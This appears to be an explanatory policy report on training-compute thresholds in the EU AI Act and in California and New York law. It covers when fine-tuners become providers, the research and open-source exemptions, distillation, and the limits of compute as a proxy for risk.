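A compute threshold is useful only if models trained with more compute are generally more capable. This has been true over the past decade, and developers have roughly doubled the compute used to train notable models every six months. But compute predicts a model's loss better than its performance on particular tasks. More efficient algorithms also let developers reach a given capability with less compute, and a specialised model may be dangerous even if it was trained with little compute. Sastry and colleagues therefore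 recommend reviewing any controls periodically and excluding small-scale computing from them.

### The European Union's two thresholds

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally classify a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

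The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk, meaning that it could cause serious harm across the EU market. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers plan their computing before a large run, so they can usually tell beforehand whether they will exceed the threshold. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that they will.

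The next table converts these thresholds, and the one used in California and New York, into H100 time and cost, assuming 40% utilisation and November 2026's median price of $3.92 an hour.

| Threshold | Where it applies | H100-hours | Cost | Time on four H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | 70,000 | $275,000 | 2 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU, presumed systemic risk | 7 million | $27.5 million | 200 years |
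| 10²⁶ FLOP | California and New York | 70 million | $275 million | 2,000 years |

The European Commission chose a threshold of 10²³ FLOP because that is typical for a model with a billion parameters trained on a large amount of data. At six operations per parameter per token, this means about 17 trillion tokens. The Commission had consulted on a different figure, but changed it after deciding that several small models among its examples were unrepresentative, because academic and non-profit groups had trained them purely for research. Pythia-6.9B and Puro-2B each took less than 2 × 10²² FLOP to train, well below the threshold, while the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 is above it, at about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

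The 10²³ FLOP threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is not general-purpose if it can only transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model trained with less than 10²³ FLOP may qualify as general-purpose.

### When a fine-tuner becomes a provider

Someone who fine-tunes another organisation's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is significant. The European Commission treats a modification as significant if

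compute used for the modification > ⅓ × compute used for the original model

Take a model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. Its training used

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

so the one-third mark is 2.4 × 10²³. The standard fine-tuning job of 100 million tokens takes 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 50,000 times less. Reaching the mark would take about 168,000 H100-hours at 40% utilisation and cost $660,000. A group with four H100s would need almost five years.

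For full fine-tuning, the rule amounts to comparing token counts, because the number of parameters doesn't change. The modifier would have to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, a threshold of 5 trillion in this example. With LoRA, which needs four operations per parameter instead of six, the threshold would be 7.5 trillion.

Reinforcement learning could come closer to the threshold. Alibaba used 17,920 GPU-hours on its 8-billion-parameter model, which would be about a tenth of the threshold in this example if the GPUs were H100s at 40% utilisation. On the same assumption, the 100,000-GPU-hour run by Khatri and colleagues would reach about 60%, though its faster chips would raise that figure and the idle time common in reinforcement learning would lower it. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications meet the criterion now, and expects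 more to do so as people use more compute on them.

A modifier may not know how much compute the original model took. If it can't estimate the figure either, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model

This fallback is usually stricter than the main rule, because most models in each category were trained with more compute than the category's threshold. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it lowers the limit about sevenfold, but the standard job still uses roughly 7,000 times less compute than the lower limit. Few people who fine-tune open-weight models should need the fallback, since they can estimate the original compute whenever the developer has published the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

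A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the modification and the new training data. If the model has systemic risk, however, the modifier takes on the full set of safety duties and must notify the Commission.

The European Commission regards everything the original developer does to a model after the main pretraining run starts, including fine-tuning, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The developer therefore cannot avoid its duties by calling each new version a modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a commercial service, who counts as having modified it may depend on who controls the weights.

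The rule that developers become providers when they use more than a third of a model's original compute is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning has made the model dangerous. The retraining in *Deep Ignorance* used about one 600th of the tokens needed to meet that threshold, and removing a model's refusals can take even less. The European Commission's underlying test is whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk changed significantly, so in principle a small run could meet it by changing the systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and specifies the one-third threshold. Developers who stay below it can probably rely on this guidance, including students and people who intend to cause harm.

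### The research and open-source exemptions

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. A university can therefore train and study such a model internally without becoming a provider. Publishing the weights may end that exemption, even if the model is free, because the European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market. The release must be part of a commercial activity to count, which many academic releases presumably are not, but the Commission's guidelines call for case-by-case assessment.

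Open-source models have a separate exemption, which does not apply to models with systemic risk. Their providers do not have to prepare technical documentation for authorities or for companies that build on the model, and providers outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

To qualify, the licence has to let anyone use, change and redistribute the model. Academics could easily get this wrong, because licences limited to non-commercial or research use do not qualify, nor do those that are free for universities but charge companies. The European Commission does allow proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously threaten public safety.

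The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to "frontier models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (*California SB 53 September 2025*, AGORA archive of AI legislation, 2025). The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes the developer makes to an existing model.

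New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to amend it, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition and counting rule almost word for word. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

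California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 (MultiState, 2025). The bill had a separate threshold for fine-tuning (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

| Law | Status in late 2026 | Models covered | When fine-tuning someone else's model brings duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Over 10²³ FLOP, with more duties over 10²⁵ | Over a third of the original compute |
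| California SB 53 | Enacted | Over 10²⁶ operations | Only if the fine-tuner has itself used that much |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Only if the fine-tuner has itself used that much |
| California SB 1047 | Vetoed | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | At least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and over $10 million, on a covered model |

The two enacted state laws put duties on "frontier developers". A developer qualifies only if it has itself used, or plans to use, enough compute to meet the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A student who fine-tunes a frontier model therefore has no duties under either law. Four A100s running at full speed for a week provide less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

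The definitions seem to allow a frontier model that has no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains an open-weight model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and a second company adds 2 × 10²⁵ of reinforcement learning. The result, at 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in total, appears to be a frontier model. But neither company has used 10²⁶ operations, so apparently neither is a frontier developer. Under the EU rules, the first company would have systemic-risk duties from the start. The second would have used only 22% of the original compute, so it would not become a provider.

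Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. California normally allows 15 days for an incident report, and New York allows 72 hours. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's amendment cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum is close to California's.

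New York also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state for their academic research on AI models. Few of them are likely to need the exemption, because a training run that the law covers would cost roughly $275 million.

SB 1047 would have made the fine-tuner responsible if fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. This was 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the EU's one third. Unlike the EU's threshold, it did not depend on the original model's compute, though a state agency could have replaced it from 2027. The $10 million condition would have made little difference, because 3 × 10²⁵ operations would cost about $82 million at November's median H100 price.

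Below that level, the bill left responsibility with the developer of the base model, which had to take reasonable care that copies and modified versions did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. But read literally, the bill counted a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative" only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly every fine-tuned model. This was probably a drafting mistake, since the bill also required developers to test for the risks of modification in general.

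### Distillation

A model distilled from a larger one can be far cheaper to train than the original, so a threshold that counts only the smaller model's training compute may miss it. The version of the RAISE Act that lawmakers first passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025) also treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if its final training run cost more than $5 million. It defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities.

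The clause would have affected fewer companies than it seems to, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. A start-up that spent $6 million distilling a leading model would have had a frontier model but no duties under the act. The clause would mainly have stopped large companies from avoiding the rules by releasing small versions of their own models. A project like s1, which used about $27 of GPU time, would have been far below the clause's $5 million threshold.

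Neither the amended RAISE Act nor California's definition of a frontier model has a distillation clause. Both count the compute used for changes that a developer makes to an existing model. Distillation trains a separate student model on a teacher model's answers and does not change the teacher, so the teacher's compute probably does not count towards the student's total. The European Commission names distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to say where one model ends and another begins.

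Developers of closed models have accused competitors of training on those models' outputs without permission. The compute thresholds don't cover this, because they depend on how much computation a developer used, not where it got its examples. A developer with a complaint has to rely on its terms of service or other areas of law.

Such accusations are hard to prove from the finished model. A similar style of answer is weak evidence, since users post chatbot conversations online and anyone may collect them, as Gudibande and colleagues did for their imitation experiments. The provider's own records are better evidence, but outsiders cannot easily check them, and small-scale collection may not stand out. Collecting 1,000 solutions, as the s1 project did, could look like ordinary use. DeepSeek took 800,000 examples from its own R1 model, and collecting that many from another company's model without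 being noticed would be much harder. The summaries of training data that the EU requires could help if providers describe data from other models in them.

### Do thresholds miss capable models?

Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk, because a model's abilities also depend on its design, the quality of its data and what developers do to it after training. Cohere develops language models, so it has an interest in how governments regulate them, but the evidence on cheap fine-tuning supports its point.

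By the six-operation rule, training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the EU presumes that the model poses systemic risk. By the same rule, DeepSeek's V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which is below the EU threshold, mainly because it uses a mixture-of-experts design. Kimi K2.5, released more than a year later, is also below that threshold at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴. All three are below the American threshold of 10²⁶.

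A fixed threshold also corresponds to a higher level of capability every year. If algorithmic efficiency triples annually, a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2026 would match one trained with 10²⁵ in August 2024, when the AI Act came into force. At the 2.1-fold annual gain estimated by Gundlach and colleagues, the newer model would need 2.3 × 10²⁴. Either way, a developer could now stay well below the threshold and still match a model that would have been presumed risky two years earlier.

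Developers may also disagree about what compute to count. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) cites Sara Hooker and other researchers on the lack of a standard method, and found only two openly published sets of guidelines. The EU guidelines have since added an annex with one method based on hardware and another on the model's design. What developers count will probably matter more as they spend a larger share of their compute on reinforcement learning and generating training data.

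The usual defense of a compute threshold is that it only has to be a first filter. The European Commission accepts that training compute is an imperfect proxy, but considers it the most suitable one for now because developers can estimate it fairly easily. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but can't rely on a promise to reduce the risks. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which it could in principle do for an efficient model like Kimi K2.5.

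This defence works reasonably well for new capabilities. The developers with the most compute usually reach a given capability first, so supervising them gives governments some warning before cheaper models catch up. It works less well for capabilities that are already dangerous, because by then a small developer may have trained the model of concern cheaply, or someone may have fine-tuned it from a downloaded copy. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

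The defence also depends on someone using the flexibility. The EU can designate a model that falls below its threshold, but the American definitions include no such power. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, though it can only recommend changes to the legislature. A yearly review is also slow for a field in which open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months.

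### Other ways to decide who has duties

California's review must consider whether developers can tell before training whether a law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. These criteria are also sensible for judging the alternatives.

Capability tests are a much closer measure of danger than training compute, and would catch a dangerous model however little compute it took. But nobody can run them before the model exists, and the results depend on how hard the testers try. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to try hard. A test also reveals little about how the model will behave after fine-tuning, unless the testers fine-tune it themselves. Requiring every small developer to run such tests would be expensive, so it makes sense to use a cheaper measure to decide who has to. The European Commission says it may consider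 benchmarks in future when deciding which models are general-purpose.

Developer size is the simplest measure, and outsiders can often check it. Because of SB 53's $500 million revenue test, developers that exceed the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold need only provide a high-level transparency report, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. But revenue has little to do with how dangerous a model is. A start-up can raise billions of dollars and train a leading model before it earns much. The original RAISE Act used spending on compute instead, which would cover such a start-up but is harder to verify.

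Lawmakers can also put more responsibility on whoever releases the base model. SB 1047 did this most directly, by requiring developers to test how people might modify a model and to take reasonable care about the results. The EU rules have a similar effect for models with systemic risk. The Commission holds those who make large changes to a model responsible because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee the effects. This suggests that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller changes.

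Requiring tests before release is probably the most practical option for dealing with cheap fine-tuning. A government cannot inspect thousands of small training runs, but it can require one well-resourced developer to fine-tune its model for harmful tasks before releasing it. OpenAI did this voluntarily with gpt-oss. If the results are bad, developers can respond by filtering the training data. The requirement would have to be limited to the most capable models, so it would still need some kind of threshold.

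Making developers liable for everything people do with their weights could also hurt academic research. Developers may decide not to publish their weights, and most of the inexpensive research that universities do with language models depends on them. A duty to test models before release and take reasonable precautions would deter publication less. Such a duty would not affect copies that people have already downloaded, or developers outside the law's reach.
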